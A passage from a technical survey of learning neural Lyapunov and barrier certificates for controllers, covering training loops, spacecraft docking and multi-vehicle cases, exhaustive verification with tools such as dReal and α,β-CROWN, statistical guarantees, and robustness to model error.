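The loop may also never end. For the cart, V' is negative definite only if a lies between 1 - √0.8 ≈ 0.10557 and about 1.894. At a = 0.1053, a thin wedge of violating states remains. If training always stops as soon as the penalties reach zero, each new counterexample raises a toward 0.10557 but never past it. Adding a margin solves the problem here. Requiring V' ≤ -0.01|x|² at the training states raises a to 0.114 after the first counterexample, and the next search finds no counterexamples.

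Larger networks can fail in ways that a margin does not fix. Retraining on one counterexample may create another, and an exhaustive search may take too long. There may also be no choice of weights that gives a valid certificate. In an older version of the loop, V is a weighted sum of fixed functions, and step 1 is a linear program. If that program has no solution, no certificate of this form exists and the loop stops. When V is a network, a loss that stays above zero does not prove that no certificate exists, because gradient descent may only have failed to find suitable weights.

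### The first joint methods

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) was the first paper to train a controller and a Lyapunov function together, according to Dawson and colleagues. The method alternates between reducing the loss and calling the solver dReal to look for counterexamples. It produced larger regions of attraction than certifying a fixed linear controller or using sums of squares did.

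However, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* calls the 2019 convergence guarantee unsound, because the method does not ensure that the controller's output at the target keeps the system there. Suppose the cart's network had learned u = -x1 - x2 + 0.05. The cart would then come to rest at x1 = 0.05. With V = 1.5x1² + x1x2 + x2²,

V' = -|x|² + 0.05(x1 + 2x2),

which is negative at every state more than 0.12 from the origin. A check that leaves out a small ball around the target would therefore pass, although it proves only that the cart ends up near the target. The two-stage method avoids the error by subtracting the network's own output at the target, so that the controller gives exactly the right input there.

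*Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Dawson, Qin, Gao and Fan, 2021) trains a single network W as a CLBF and builds the controller from it. Training W requires penalties that keep it below some level on the safe states and above that level on the unsafe ones, plus a penalty where no input can make W fall. The two-stage paper lists the 2021 work among those that validated their controllers on sampled trajectories. Samples are especially weak evidence if the unsafe region is a bounded obstacle, because no continuously differentiable W can then meet the conditions at every safe state, but the violations may occupy so little space that random samples miss them.

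### Sampling on both sides of the boundary

The choice of training states strongly affects how large a region the method can certify. Training tends to shrink the sublevel set towards the target if all the states lie outside the current region of attraction, but if they all lie inside, no term in the loss favours a larger set. For a pole balanced on a cart, a system with four state variables, the final region filled less than 1 per cent of the training box, so random samples would almost always fall outside it.

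*Two-Stage Learning* chooses its training samples using Zubov's function W, which is below 1 exactly on the region of attraction. A network with outputs between 0 and 1 approximates W. In the first stage, gradient steps move one batch of states into the set W ≤ c, for a level c just below 1, and another batch to where W is almost 1. The training box starts small and expands to contain simulated trajectories that converge.

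The loss penalises departures from Zubov's equation and from the values that W should take. Those values depend on the entire future trajectory, but a short simulation is enough, because

W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀ᵀ |φ(t, x)|^p dt + tanh⁻¹ W(φ(T, x))),

where φ(t, x) is the state reached at time t, and a and p are positive constants. The network supplies the value at the end of the simulated stretch, so T can be as short as 0.01 seconds. The second stage is a counterexample loop with a gradient-based search. Extra penalties keep the level sets from moving much.

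Both stages were necessary on the pole and on a planar quadrotor, a four-rotor drone confined to a vertical plane. With random sampling, or with the counterexample loop alone, no run passed any check. With the first stage alone, every run passed a test on sampled trajectories, but a gradient search found violations in each run.

The table compares the regions' average volumes with the best result among three earlier methods. The double integrator has the same equations as the cart.

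| System | State variables | Best earlier method | Two-stage method | Strongest check passed for the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 303 | Formal verification |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | Formal verification |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | Formal verification |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | Gradient search |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | None | 1.2 billion | Sampled trajectories |

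The paper's abstract reports volume gains of 5 to 150,000 times, but the averages in the paper put the gain for the double integrator at only 2.3 times. The largest gain is for the planar quadrotor, where no one has proved that the whole region is valid. Volume also exaggerates differences in high dimensions. If the quadrotor's region grew equally in all six dimensions, 150,000 times the volume would mean about 7 times the width.

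### A surrogate that is stable by design

Another way to measure a violation is to ask how much the system's velocity would have to change to remove it. Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, build their loss on this idea. Let F(x) be the velocity of the closed loop, q = ∇V/|∇V| the direction in which V rises fastest, and ω a positive definite function that sets the required rate of decrease. The surrogate is an imaginary system with velocity

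F̂ = F - q[q · F + ω]₊.

This is the velocity closest to F that satisfies V' ≤ -|∇V|ω. The surrogate is therefore stable for any weights if V is positive definite and radially unbounded. A Polyak-Łojasiewicz network guarantees both properties.

The real system generally cannot follow the surrogate. For the cart, the correction may change x1', which must equal the velocity x2 whatever the input. Training therefore reduces the gap between the two systems,

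e = |F - F̂| = [V' + |∇V|ω]₊/|∇V|.

This is the usual hinge penalty for decrease, divided by the steepness of V.

The controller starts from a linear rule -Kx that stabilises the system near the target. Let s(x) be the amount by which this rule misses the required decrease, or zero if it doesn't. The full controller is

u = -Kx - s(x) L_g V(x)ᵀ/(|L_g V(x)|² + ε).

Substituting the correction into V' shows that a fraction ε/(|L_g V|² + ε) of the shortfall remains. The correction removes nearly all of the shortfall where the input strongly affects V, but none of it where L_g V = 0, and there only a change in V or ω can remove it. Training therefore concentrates on these states, which determine whether V is a CLF.

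V starts as the quadratic function that solves Lyapunov's equation for the linearised system. For the cart with K = (1, 1), this is 1.5x1² + x1x2 + x2², which is already a valid Lyapunov function.

Pauli and Barreau prove that the trained controller always stabilises some neighbourhood of the target, because the correction is much smaller than the linear term there. For global stability, they require e < ω outside a ball on which the local guarantee holds. The formula for e makes this condition equivalent to V' < 0, so using the surrogate still requires checking the real closed loop. In tests on two systems with two state variables each, they searched for violations on the surface L_g V = 0, both in the training box and in a box 1.4 times as wide. They found none, but note that this search is not a formal certificate.

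### Learning a motion that is both safe and stable

In some robotics tasks, the designer can choose the whole velocity field. An engineer guides a robot arm through a movement several times, and a network f learns to output a velocity for every position of the hand. A separate controller makes the arm follow these velocities. Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, train f together with a Lyapunov function and a barrier certificate, so that the hand reaches its goal without touching fixed obstacles.

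An earlier method corrects the motion while the robot runs, using certificates chosen in advance. The safety and stability constraints can then conflict, and the robot has to give up some safety or some stability. Joint training can change the motion and both certificates before the robot moves, but the robot then follows the demonstrations less closely.

It cannot remove every conflict. If all states with B ≤ 0 converge to the goal, they cannot form a closed ring around an obstacle, for the same topological reason that limits compatible pairs, so B must leave a gap of uncertified positions at each obstacle.

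Binny and colleagues first fit f to the demonstrations and then trained all three networks with a counterexample loop. They tested eight handwriting shapes in the plane, with five demonstrations each. An earlier polynomial method produced no satisfactory result for two shapes whose demonstrations passed through the obstacle. The neural method matched the path shapes better on all six of the others and had a lower mean squared error on four of them. On the N shape, its error was 0.084, against 0.020 for the polynomial method. They also ran the learned motions on a real robot arm.

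The guarantee is statistical. Their loss uses a leaky hinge, which keeps falling as a condition is satisfied by a wider margin. Large margins at some states can offset violations at others, so a low loss does not show that even the training states satisfy the conditions. After training, they draw a fresh sample and apply conformal prediction, which uses the errors in a sample to bound the errors in new cases. If the test succeeds, they can be at least 99 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of the workspace satisfies all the conditions.

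The remaining 1 per cent can matter, since in a workspace two units wide it could be a disc of radius 0.11. Violations are likely near the goal, where V has to be zero. The method makes V zero there by removing the constant terms from its network, but with most smooth activation functions V is then nearly linear close to the goal. Unless its slope at the goal is exactly zero, V is negative on one side. Binny and colleagues acknowledge that the true region of attraction also remains unknown.

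### Reach-while-avoid certificates in discrete time

Many controllers act at fixed intervals, so that the next state is f(x, π(x)) for some function f. A reach-while-avoid task requires the system to arrive in a goal set without passing through an unsafe state. Mandal and colleagues prove this with one function V and three numbers, α > β and ε > 0, that satisfy three conditions:

- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state.
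- V(x) - V(f(x, π(x))) ≥ ε at every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ β.
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state.

V must also have a lower bound m. A run starts with V at most β, and V falls at every step until the system reaches the goal. V therefore never reaches α, so the run never enters an unsafe state. Since V cannot fall below m, the system reaches the goal within (β - m)/ε steps, rounded up. States with V between β and α form a buffer that no run from a starting state enters before reaching the goal.

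Suppose we record the braked cart's state every 0.1 time units and use V = 1.5x1² + x1x2 + x2². V is at least 1.25 at or beyond the wall, so we can set α = 1.25. The starting states are those with V ≤ 1.2, so β = 1.2, and the goal is V ≤ 0.05. V falls by at least 5 per cent per step, which is at least 0.0025 outside the goal. With ε = 0.0025, the certificate proves that the cart reaches the goal within 480 steps. Using the 5 per cent decrease directly gives a bound of 62 steps, so a fixed ε can greatly overestimate the time.

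The conditions do not restrict the step after the system reaches the goal, so they suit a task that ends on arrival, such as docking. A system that must remain at its goal needs a further condition.

### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues applied these certificates to a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft that has to dock with another. The state is its position and velocity in a plane, relative to the other craft. Thrusters supply up to 1 newton along each axis, and a standard linear approximation of orbital motion gives the next state. The speed must not exceed 0.2 metres per second plus a small allowance that grows with distance, so the limit at 10 metres is about 0.22 metres per second.

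They first trained controllers by reinforcement learning and ran each of seven network designs from 4,000 random starts at rest. Six designs docked in at least 99 per cent of runs, but obeying the speed limit was much less reliable. Networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons obeyed it in 5 per cent of runs, those with 64 neurons in all runs, and those with 200 in 92 per cent. Docking took at least 50 steps on average, too many to verify by chaining a copy of the network for each step.

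The certified version used small networks. The controller had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and V had two of 30. An exhaustive search checked for violations, and training continued on states sampled near each one. This counterexample loop retrained both networks, so the certificate applies to the retrained controller.

The decrease condition applies only where V ≤ β, so it barely constrains a network that assigns values above β almost everywhere. Only the penalty at the starting states prevents this, so the training set must include enough of these states. Training also begins with random weights, which may give states in the goal a high value, and a step into the goal then counts as a rise in V.

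Filtered certificates avoid the problem at the goal. A short program around the network returns -10 for every goal state and 1.2 for every unsafe state, and calls the network only for the remaining states. With β = 1 and α just above it, the condition on unsafe states then holds automatically. A step into the goal no longer has to lower V, but a step into an unsafe state still counts as a violation.

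Mandal and colleagues tested squares of starting positions extending 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 metres either side of the target, with five attempts at each size and a limit of 12 hours. Without filters, only one of the 25 attempts succeeded, on the smallest square. With filters, all five attempts succeeded at 2 metres, in just under two hours on average. Two of five succeeded at 3 metres, and none at 4 or 5 metres.

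They chained certificates to cover larger squares. Once a controller and certificate work for a small square, the states with V ≤ β become part of the goal for the next pair, so the new controller only has to bring the spacecraft to one of those states. A simple program then switches to the earlier controller. Each new stage covers more starting states, allows the spacecraft into more of the surrounding space, or both. Every stage reaches its goal in finitely many steps, so the whole chain does too.

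The longest chain had five stages:

| Starting positions, metres either side of the target | Total time so far, hours | Successful attempts at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 2 of 5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 5 of 5 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 5 of 5 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 5 of 5 |
| 11 | 5.7 | 5 of 5 |

These times count only the fastest of the five attempts at each stage, so the total computation was considerably greater than the table shows. The result is still a large improvement, since a single certificate had failed at 4 metres. The proof gives only a weak bound on how long docking takes, because with ε = 10⁻⁷, V may take up to ten million steps to fall by 1.

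### Several vehicles at once

A single certificate for a group of vehicles has to take all their states as input, which soon makes training and checking impractical. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each vehicle i its own Lyapunov function Vi and barrier function hi. They require

Vi' ≤ λi1V1 + ... + λiqVq,

where only the vehicle itself and its current neighbours contribute. The coefficients between different vehicles must be nonnegative, and all eigenvalues of the matrix Λ that contains the coefficients must have negative real parts.

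For two vehicles, the conditions might be V1' ≤ -V1 + 0.5V2 and V2' ≤ -V2 + 0.5V1. V1 may rise temporarily if V2 is large, for instance when one vehicle makes way for the other. But adding the inequalities gives (V1 + V2)' ≤ -0.5(V1 + V2), so the sum shrinks at least as fast as e^(-0.5t). If the coefficient were 2 instead of 0.5, the coefficient matrix would have an eigenvalue of 1 and the sum could grow.

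The barrier condition has the same form with the inequality reversed, hi' ≥ μi1h1 + ... + μiqhq, and the coefficients between different vehicles are again nonnegative. When hi reaches zero and the other vehicles are still safe, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so hi cannot fall below zero.

Training starts from a controller obtained by reinforcement learning or by imitating a conventional one. The loss adds the hinge penalties to a penalty for departing from that controller. The counterexample loop verifies each vehicle separately and adds 20 slightly altered copies of every violation. Zhou and colleagues report that, in simulation, four wheeled robots drove past three round obstacles to their goals without colliding. They also tested a line of four road vehicles.

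Zhou and colleagues also propose training on a small group and reusing the certificates in a larger one without new verification, but their theorem does not establish this. It matches each vehicle in the new group to a different one in the verified group, with the same equations and corresponding neighbours, so the new group cannot be larger.

Matching each vehicle to one with similar neighbours would not be enough either. Suppose vehicles stand in a row, each with coefficient -1 for itself and 0.6 for each adjacent vehicle. With four vehicles, the largest eigenvalue of Λ is about -0.03, so the group is stable. Adding a fifth vehicle raises it to about 0.04, so the proof fails, even though every vehicle in the longer row has the same kind of neighbourhood as one in the shorter row.

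## Checking a trained certificate over every state

A training loss of zero shows only that a certificate's inequalities hold at the sampled states, and they may still fail elsewhere. Suppose they fail inside a disc of radius 0.01 somewhere in a square of side 2. Ten thousand random states have about a 46 per cent chance of all missing the disc. In six dimensions, a ball of the same radius fills less than one part in 10¹³ of the corresponding cube, so random samples would almost never land in it. The stability and safety theorems don't apply if the inequalities fail even in so small a region, because a trajectory may stall in it or escape through it.

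We write each inequality as c(x) ≤ 0, as in the training loss. To cover every state in finitely many steps, a proof must show that the inequality holds on a whole piece of the region at each step.

### Grids and Lipschitz constants

The simplest method extends the result at one state to its neighbours. If c has Lipschitz constant L, its values at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them, measured here as the largest difference in any coordinate. Suppose L = 10 and c is at most -0.1 at the centre of a cell. Then c ≤ 0 at every state within 0.01 of the centre. Checking a square of side 2 therefore requires cells of width 0.02, or 100 per axis and 10⁴ in total.

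With six state variables, the same calculation needs 10¹² cells. At a million cells per second, the check would take about 12 days. With twelve variables, it would take about 32 billion years.

A second difficulty is finding a tight Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying the norms of a network's weight matrices gives a valid constant, but it is often far too large, and doubling L in six dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 64. A constant estimated from data may be too small, which would invalidate the proof.

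A uniform grid also wastes effort where the inequality holds by a wide margin. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, instead divide the region into triangles, or simplices in higher dimensions. Their barrier function W is linear on each triangle, which makes it equivalent to a ReLU network, and the safe states are those with W ≤ 0. The system moves in discrete steps. Its equations are unknown, but one step has a known Lipschitz constant L. At each corner x of triangle i, with observed next state x⁺, they require

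W(x⁺) - γᵢW(x) + bLcᵢ < 0.

Here γᵢ ≥ 0 is a number chosen for the triangle, b bounds the slope of W, and cᵢ is the length of the longest side.

A state inside the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, so W at that state is the same weighted average of its values at the corners. The next state lies within Lcᵢ of the next state from each corner, so the values of W at these next states differ by at most bLcᵢ. Hence W(x⁺) < γᵢW(x) throughout the triangle, and a state with W ≤ 0 is always followed by another state with W ≤ 0. The triangles need to be small only where the margin is small.

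Strong and colleagues tested the method on systems with two state variables. For a nonlinear system, it found a larger safe set than the best sublevel set of x1² + x2². For a linear system with an input, it found a safe set close to the largest possible one. But because bLcᵢ is positive, the method can certify only sets whose boundary states all move strictly inwards. The cart without a brake circles the target forever, and its motion preserves area, so no set of states can move strictly inside itself. The method therefore cannot certify the unit disc for this cart, however small the triangles are. Standard triangulation also becomes difficult beyond six dimensions, although recent algorithms can handle up to 17.

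### Solvers and integer programs

A satisfiability solver for real numbers searches a box for a state with c(x) > 0. One such solver, dReal, computes the range of each operation in the formula from the ranges of its inputs. It discards any box whose ranges rule out c(x) > 0, splits the others and repeats. It can handle sines, exponentials and smooth activation functions as well as polynomials.

If dReal reports that no violation exists, that result is a proof. Otherwise it returns a small box in which c may exceed -δ, where δ is a tolerance the user sets, so a reported violation can be false. For the braked cart with V = 1.5x1² + x1x2 + x2², V' = -(x1² + x2²) is never positive. But with δ = 0.001, dReal may report a violation within 0.032 of the target, because V' is above -0.001 there.

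A successful solver check proves the same thing whether V is a trained network or a formula proposed by a language model. If the language model proposed the squared distance for the braked cart, a search for states away from the target with V' ≥ 0 would find the states where the cart is at rest. A proof assistant such as Lean checks a written proof step by step, which avoids numerical tolerances and can cover an unbounded region. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement describes the intended system.

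Mixed-integer programming suits networks of ReLU units. If a unit's input y lies between l < 0 and r > 0, its output z = max(0, y) satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ ra, z ≤ y - l(1 - a),

where a is either 0 or 1. Setting a = 0 forces z to be 0, and a = 1 forces z to equal y. The network thus becomes a set of linear constraints, with one binary variable for each unit whose input can change sign. The program maximises c subject to these constraints. A maximum of at most zero proves the inequality, and a positive maximum comes with a real violation.

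The method is exact apart from rounding, but the equations of motion and everything else in c must also be piecewise linear. Each additional unit can double the number of sign patterns. For the spacecraft docking controller, the decrease condition contains one copy of the controller and two of V, which together have 160 hidden units. If these are all ReLU units with undecided signs, there are about 10⁴⁸ patterns, although a solver can usually rule out many at once.

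*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that both approaches scale poorly because they make limited use of graphics processors, which can perform thousands of calculations in parallel.

### Linear bounds and splitting

α,β-CROWN, the program that Li and colleagues describe, uses a faster but inexact calculation in each step. It bounds c above and below by linear functions over a box. A linear function reaches its minimum and maximum at corners of the box, so the program can compute these values directly.

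For a ReLU unit whose input y lies between l < 0 and r > 0, the bounds are

sy ≤ max(0, y) ≤ r(y - l)/(r - l), for any slope s between 0 and 1.

If y cannot change sign, the unit is exactly linear and needs no approximation.

The cart's controller u = -x1 - x2 is small enough to check by hand. With two ReLU units, it is

u = -x1 - max(0, x2) + max(0, -x2).

The high-order barrier function for the wall requires u ≤ 1 - x1 - 2x2. The controller meets this requirement with a margin of

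m = 1 - 2x2 + max(0, x2) - max(0, -x2).

Suppose the speed is at most 0.8. The two units combine to give x2, so m = 1 - x2 and the true minimum is 0.2. Using only the range of each term gives m ≥ 1 - 1.6 + 0 - 0.8 = -1.4, which proves nothing. With linear bounds, the first unit is at least sx2 and the second is at most 0.4 - 0.5x2, so

m ≥ 0.6 - (1.5 - s)x2.

This is better because the terms in x2 can partly cancel. Setting s = 0 still gives a negative minimum, -0.6, but s = 1 gives the exact value, 0.2. The program can search for good slopes automatically.

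Splitting the box also works, even with s = 0. For x2 between 0 and 0.8, neither unit's input changes sign, so the bound is exact and m ≥ 0.2. For x2 between -0.8 and 0, m ≥ 1. Together, these bounds prove the inequality for the whole box. In this procedure, called branch and bound, the program bounds c on each box, discards the boxes where the inequality is settled, and splits the rest.

The bound for s = 0 is 0.6 - 1.5x2, which does not contain x1, so halving the range of x1 would not help. Li and colleagues usually split the coordinate for which the coefficient's magnitude times the width of the range is largest.

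In a deeper network, the program works backwards from the output. At each layer, it replaces each unit that has a positive coefficient with its lower bound and each unit that has a negative coefficient with its upper bound, until only the state variables remain. This takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Before splitting boxes, the program searches for violations by following gradients. A run ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no decision.

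The bounds can also guide training. In certified training, the loss penalises a negative lower bound on each box of a partition, and training splits the boxes where the bound stays negative. A loss of zero is a proof, because every term covers a whole box. Li and colleagues report that, for a planar quadrotor, a model from certified training was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

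### Near the target

All these methods need V' to be below zero by some margin, but V' is zero at the target. On the square where both coordinates lie between -1 and 1, the cart's V' = -(x1² + x2²) has a Lipschitz constant of 4. A grid with 100 cells per axis therefore proves that V' ≤ 0 only in cells whose centres are at least 0.2 from the target. A finer grid shrinks the unproven region around the target but cannot eliminate it.

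Li and colleagues leave out a small sublevel set and require V' ≤ -κV only where V lies between c1 and c2. V then falls from c2 to c1 within ln(c2/c1)/κ time units. For the cart, with κ = 0.55, c2 = 1.25 and c1 = 0.01, this is 8.8 time units. As before, because the check leaves out the states near the target, it proves only that the cart ends up within 0.12 of the target.

A separate argument can complete the proof. Write the closed loop as x' = Ax + e(x), where A is the matrix for the braked cart and e is whatever a neural controller adds to it. If |e(x)| ≤ ρ|x| near the target, then

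V' ≤ -(1 - 3.62ρ)|x|²,

so any ρ up to 0.27 is small enough. To establish such a ρ, one can bound the closed loop's matrix of partial derivatives on a small ball around the target. If this matrix differs from A by at most ρ in norm throughout the ball, and the target is exactly an equilibrium, the condition on e follows. Unlike V', this bound can hold with a margin at the target itself, so branch and bound can verify it. The ball must contain a sublevel set of the quadratic V that includes the states left out earlier.

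For discrete time, a sample program by Li and colleagues instead adds a tolerance, requiring that V(x⁺) - 0.9V(x) < 10⁻⁶. Far from the target, V must then fall by nearly 10 per cent per step. Near the target, V can rise slightly, so the condition guarantees only that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵.

### At the edge of the box

The verifier works on boxes, but sublevel sets usually have curved boundaries, so a box can include states outside the chosen sublevel set. Proving that V decreases everywhere in the box is often too strict, because those states don't matter. Li and colleagues therefore check that each state either satisfies the decrease condition or lies outside the range c1 ≤ V ≤ c2. Many boxes can then be verified using only bounds on V, which show that every state in the box is outside this range.

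The sublevel set may also extend beyond the box, where V' is unchecked. For the cart and the box from -1 to 1 in each coordinate, the whole set V ≤ c fits inside only for c up to 0.83. The set does not have to fit inside, though, as long as the velocity does not point out of the box at any point on its faces where V ≤ c2. On the face x1 = 1, the velocity points outwards only if x2 > 0, where V = 1.5 + x2 + x2² is above 1.5. On the face x2 = 1, x2' = -x1 - 1 is never positive. The other two faces follow by symmetry. The part of the set V ≤ 1.5 inside the box is therefore forward invariant, and it includes the start at rest at x1 = -1, which the ellipse V ≤ 1.25 left out.

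A discrete-time system can jump across a face of the box, so the check must show that the next state is in the box for every state in the chosen part of the sublevel set.

### Bounding a network's gradient

In discrete time, the program needs only the values of V at the current and next states. In continuous time, V' and h' also contain the network's gradient. By the chain rule, this gradient is a product of matrices, one for each layer, formed from the layer's weights and the slopes of its activation functions. α,β-CROWN adds this calculation to the network and bounds the result as it would any other function.

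Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, derive linear bounds for each matrix and then for the products. If a ≥ a0 and b ≥ b0, then (a - a0)(b - b0) ≥ 0, which gives

ab ≥ a0b + b0a - a0b0.

The right-hand side is linear in a and b. It falls short of ab by at most the product of the widths of their ranges, so halving both ranges reduces this maximum error to a quarter. The same inequality bounds the product of the gradient and the equations of motion.

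ReLU units cause a particular problem here because their slope jumps from 0 to 1 when their input changes sign. On a box where the input can change sign, the bounds on the slope stay at 0 and 1, however small the box. For a smooth function such as tanh, the bounds tighten as the box shrinks. Vertovec and colleagues used tanh in all their tests and found that it gave the largest invariant sets.

A CBF also requires that some permitted input satisfy the inequality. As with a CLF under input limits, the best value of each input lies at one end of its range, so the program can evaluate the ends instead of searching over all inputs.

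Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices. For each simplex, their program proves that the certificate's conditions hold, proves that they fail, or splits the simplex along its longest edge. The test systems had two to four state variables, and the computer had a modest graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. All six trained networks in the table passed.

| Units in each hidden layer | Simplices examined | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
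|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | Not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | Not applicable |

Where both methods finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster. The time does not depend on network size alone. The last network needed about 2,100 times as many simplices as the first, although their hidden layers are the same size. Most of the splitting happened where h or the margin of its inequality was close to zero.

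The conditions in this study do not cover the outer edge of the state space. If a certified set reaches that edge, the proof holds only until a trajectory leaves the checked region. Li and colleagues avoid this problem for barrier functions by requiring the box they check to contain the whole safe set.

### Letting a barrier certificate rise temporarily

An ordinary barrier certificate in discrete time must not rise at any step. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, relax this rule by looking k steps ahead. For some ε ≥ 0, their function B must meet four conditions:

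- B ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B > (k - 1)ε at every unsafe state.
- From any state with B ≤ (k - 1)ε, B rises by at most ε in one step.
- From any state with B ≤ 0, B is no higher after k steps than it was at first.

A run starts with B ≤ 0 and has B ≤ 0 again after every k steps. In between, B can rise to at most (k - 1)ε, which is below its value at any unsafe state. With k = 1, the conditions reduce to those of an ordinary barrier certificate.

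One example is the system x1⁺ = 1.2x2, x2⁺ = 0.5x1, with B equal to the larger of |x1| and |x2|, minus 1. From (0, 1) the system moves to (1.2, 0), and B rises from 0 to 0.2, so B is not an ordinary barrier certificate. But two steps multiply both coordinates by 0.6, so B meets the relaxed conditions with k = 2 and ε = 0.25, provided that B is above 0.25 at every unsafe state. An ordinary certificate also exists, since the larger of |x1| and 1.2|x2| never rises, but k-induction allows the simpler function B.

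Wooding and colleagues trained a certificate for a system with two state variables, using k = 2 and ε = 0.1. The network had one hidden layer of four sine and cosine units. dReal found a counterexample to the first candidate, so they retrained the network with 20 states near the counterexample, and dReal then found none. The final function fails the ordinary test near (0.639, -2), where the published formula (with rounded coefficients) rises by about 0.0035 in one step.

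The definition assumes that the system never leaves the checked region, here a square from -2 to 2 in each coordinate. The published equations violate this assumption, since x1 exceeds 2 after 11 steps from the starting state (1.5, -1). The certificate therefore proves only that the system avoids the unsafe rectangle until it leaves the square.

Looking k steps ahead also makes the check harder, because the solver has to handle the equations of motion composed with themselves k times. Wooding and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same scaling limits as satisfiability solvers.

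### What a statistical guarantee covers

When an exhaustive check takes too much computation, researchers can test a trained certificate on fresh random states. In the basic form of conformal prediction, they draw N states and record the largest value of c among them. If they draw one more state in the same way, its value of c exceeds this maximum with probability at most 1/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 states is equally likely to have the largest value. This probability is taken over the draws of both the N test states and the new one.

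Binny and colleagues give a guarantee for their learned robot motions that holds with 99 per cent confidence for 99 per cent of the workspace. The confidence refers to the draw of the test sample, and the 99 per cent of the workspace is the share of states covered. If a test finds no violations, 459 independent states are enough for such a guarantee, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. This number does not depend on the number of state variables.

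Neither figure is the probability that a trajectory is safe or converges. In a square of side 2, a ring of radius 0.3 and width 0.02 around the target covers less than 1 per cent of the area, but every trajectory that starts outside the ring must cross it to reach the target. If V fails to decrease on the ring, the certificate does not prove that any of these trajectories converges, even though more than 99 per cent of states satisfy the condition.

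Generalisation bounds use the training states themselves, so no separate test sample is needed. But training has chosen the network to fit these states, and the bound must therefore hold for every network that training could have produced. If there are M possible networks and the chosen one has no violations at N independent training states, then with probability at least 1 - δ its violations cover at most a share

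(ln M + ln(1/δ))/N

of the states, weighted by how likely the sampling is to draw them. For a network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, ln M is about 22,200. A guarantee of 99 per cent with 99 per cent confidence then takes about 2.2 million training states, against 459 fresh ones. More refined bounds replace ln M with other measures of how flexibly the network can fit data, but they also limit only the share of violating states.

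## From the mathematical model to the physical system

Even an exhaustive check of a certificate covers only the equations used in the check. A physical cart has friction that the equations leave out, a motor of limited strength, sensors with errors, and a computer that updates the input at intervals. Each weakens the guarantee for the physical system differently, and most remedies require the certificate's inequalities to hold with a margin.

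### Error in the equations of motion

Suppose the real cart obeys x' = F(x) + d, where F is the closed loop under u = -x1 - x2 and d is an unknown error of size at most 0.05, which may change over time. With V = 1.5x1² + x1x2 + x2², whose gradient is at most 3.62|x|,

V' = -|x|² + ∇V · d ≤ -|x|² + 0.181|x|.

V is therefore certain to fall only where |x| exceeds 0.18. The smallest sublevel set that contains the ball |x| ≤ 0.18 is V ≤ 0.059, which extends 0.29 from the target. The proof now shows that the cart converges to a ball of radius 0.29 around the target, but does not describe its motion inside that ball. The bound is conservative. For example, a constant error moves the cart's resting point by at most 0.08.

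Input-to-state stability, which Sontag introduced in 1989, turns this into a general property. A system has it if

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup |d|)

for every start and every bounded error. The function β increases with the initial distance and shrinks to zero over time, and γ is a class K function. For the cart, V gives

|x(t)| ≤ 1.62e^(-0.27t)|x(0)| + 5.86 sup |d|.

The first term is the earlier bound on convergence, and the second gives the radius of 0.29 when the error is 0.05. The ball's radius is proportional to the error.

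Asymptotic stability of the error-free model does not guarantee that the state stays bounded under a bounded error. For example, the system x' = -x + xd settles at zero when the error d is zero, but when d = 2 it becomes x' = x, and the state grows without limit from any nonzero starting point.

How the error varies with the state also matters. If the error is at most 0.27|x|, the cart still converges to the target itself, as in the earlier argument for states near the target. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) trains CLFs for additive disturbances whose bound depends on the state.

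### The same error at the edge of the safe set

Suppose a controller achieves h' ≥ -ah according to the model, the gradient of h is at most L, and the model's velocity is wrong by at most ε. The real system then satisfies only h' ≥ -ah - Lε. Integrating this inequality from a start with h ≥ 0 gives

h(t) ≥ -Lε/a.

The system may leave the safe set, but it stays in the slightly larger set where h ≥ -Lε/a, provided that the model's inequality also holds there. This property is called input-to-state safety. As with stability, the violation shrinks to zero as the error does.

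The filter for the wall applies the barrier condition twice, so the errors accumulate. With both gains at 1 and an error of 0.05, ψ1 = 1 - x1 - x2 can fall to -0.07, and the cart can pass the wall by up to 0.12. With both gains at 2, it can pass the wall by up to about 0.05. Higher gains reduce the effect of model error but make the cart brake later and harder.

To restore the original set, the controller can satisfy a stricter inequality in the model:

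h' ≥ -ah + Lε.

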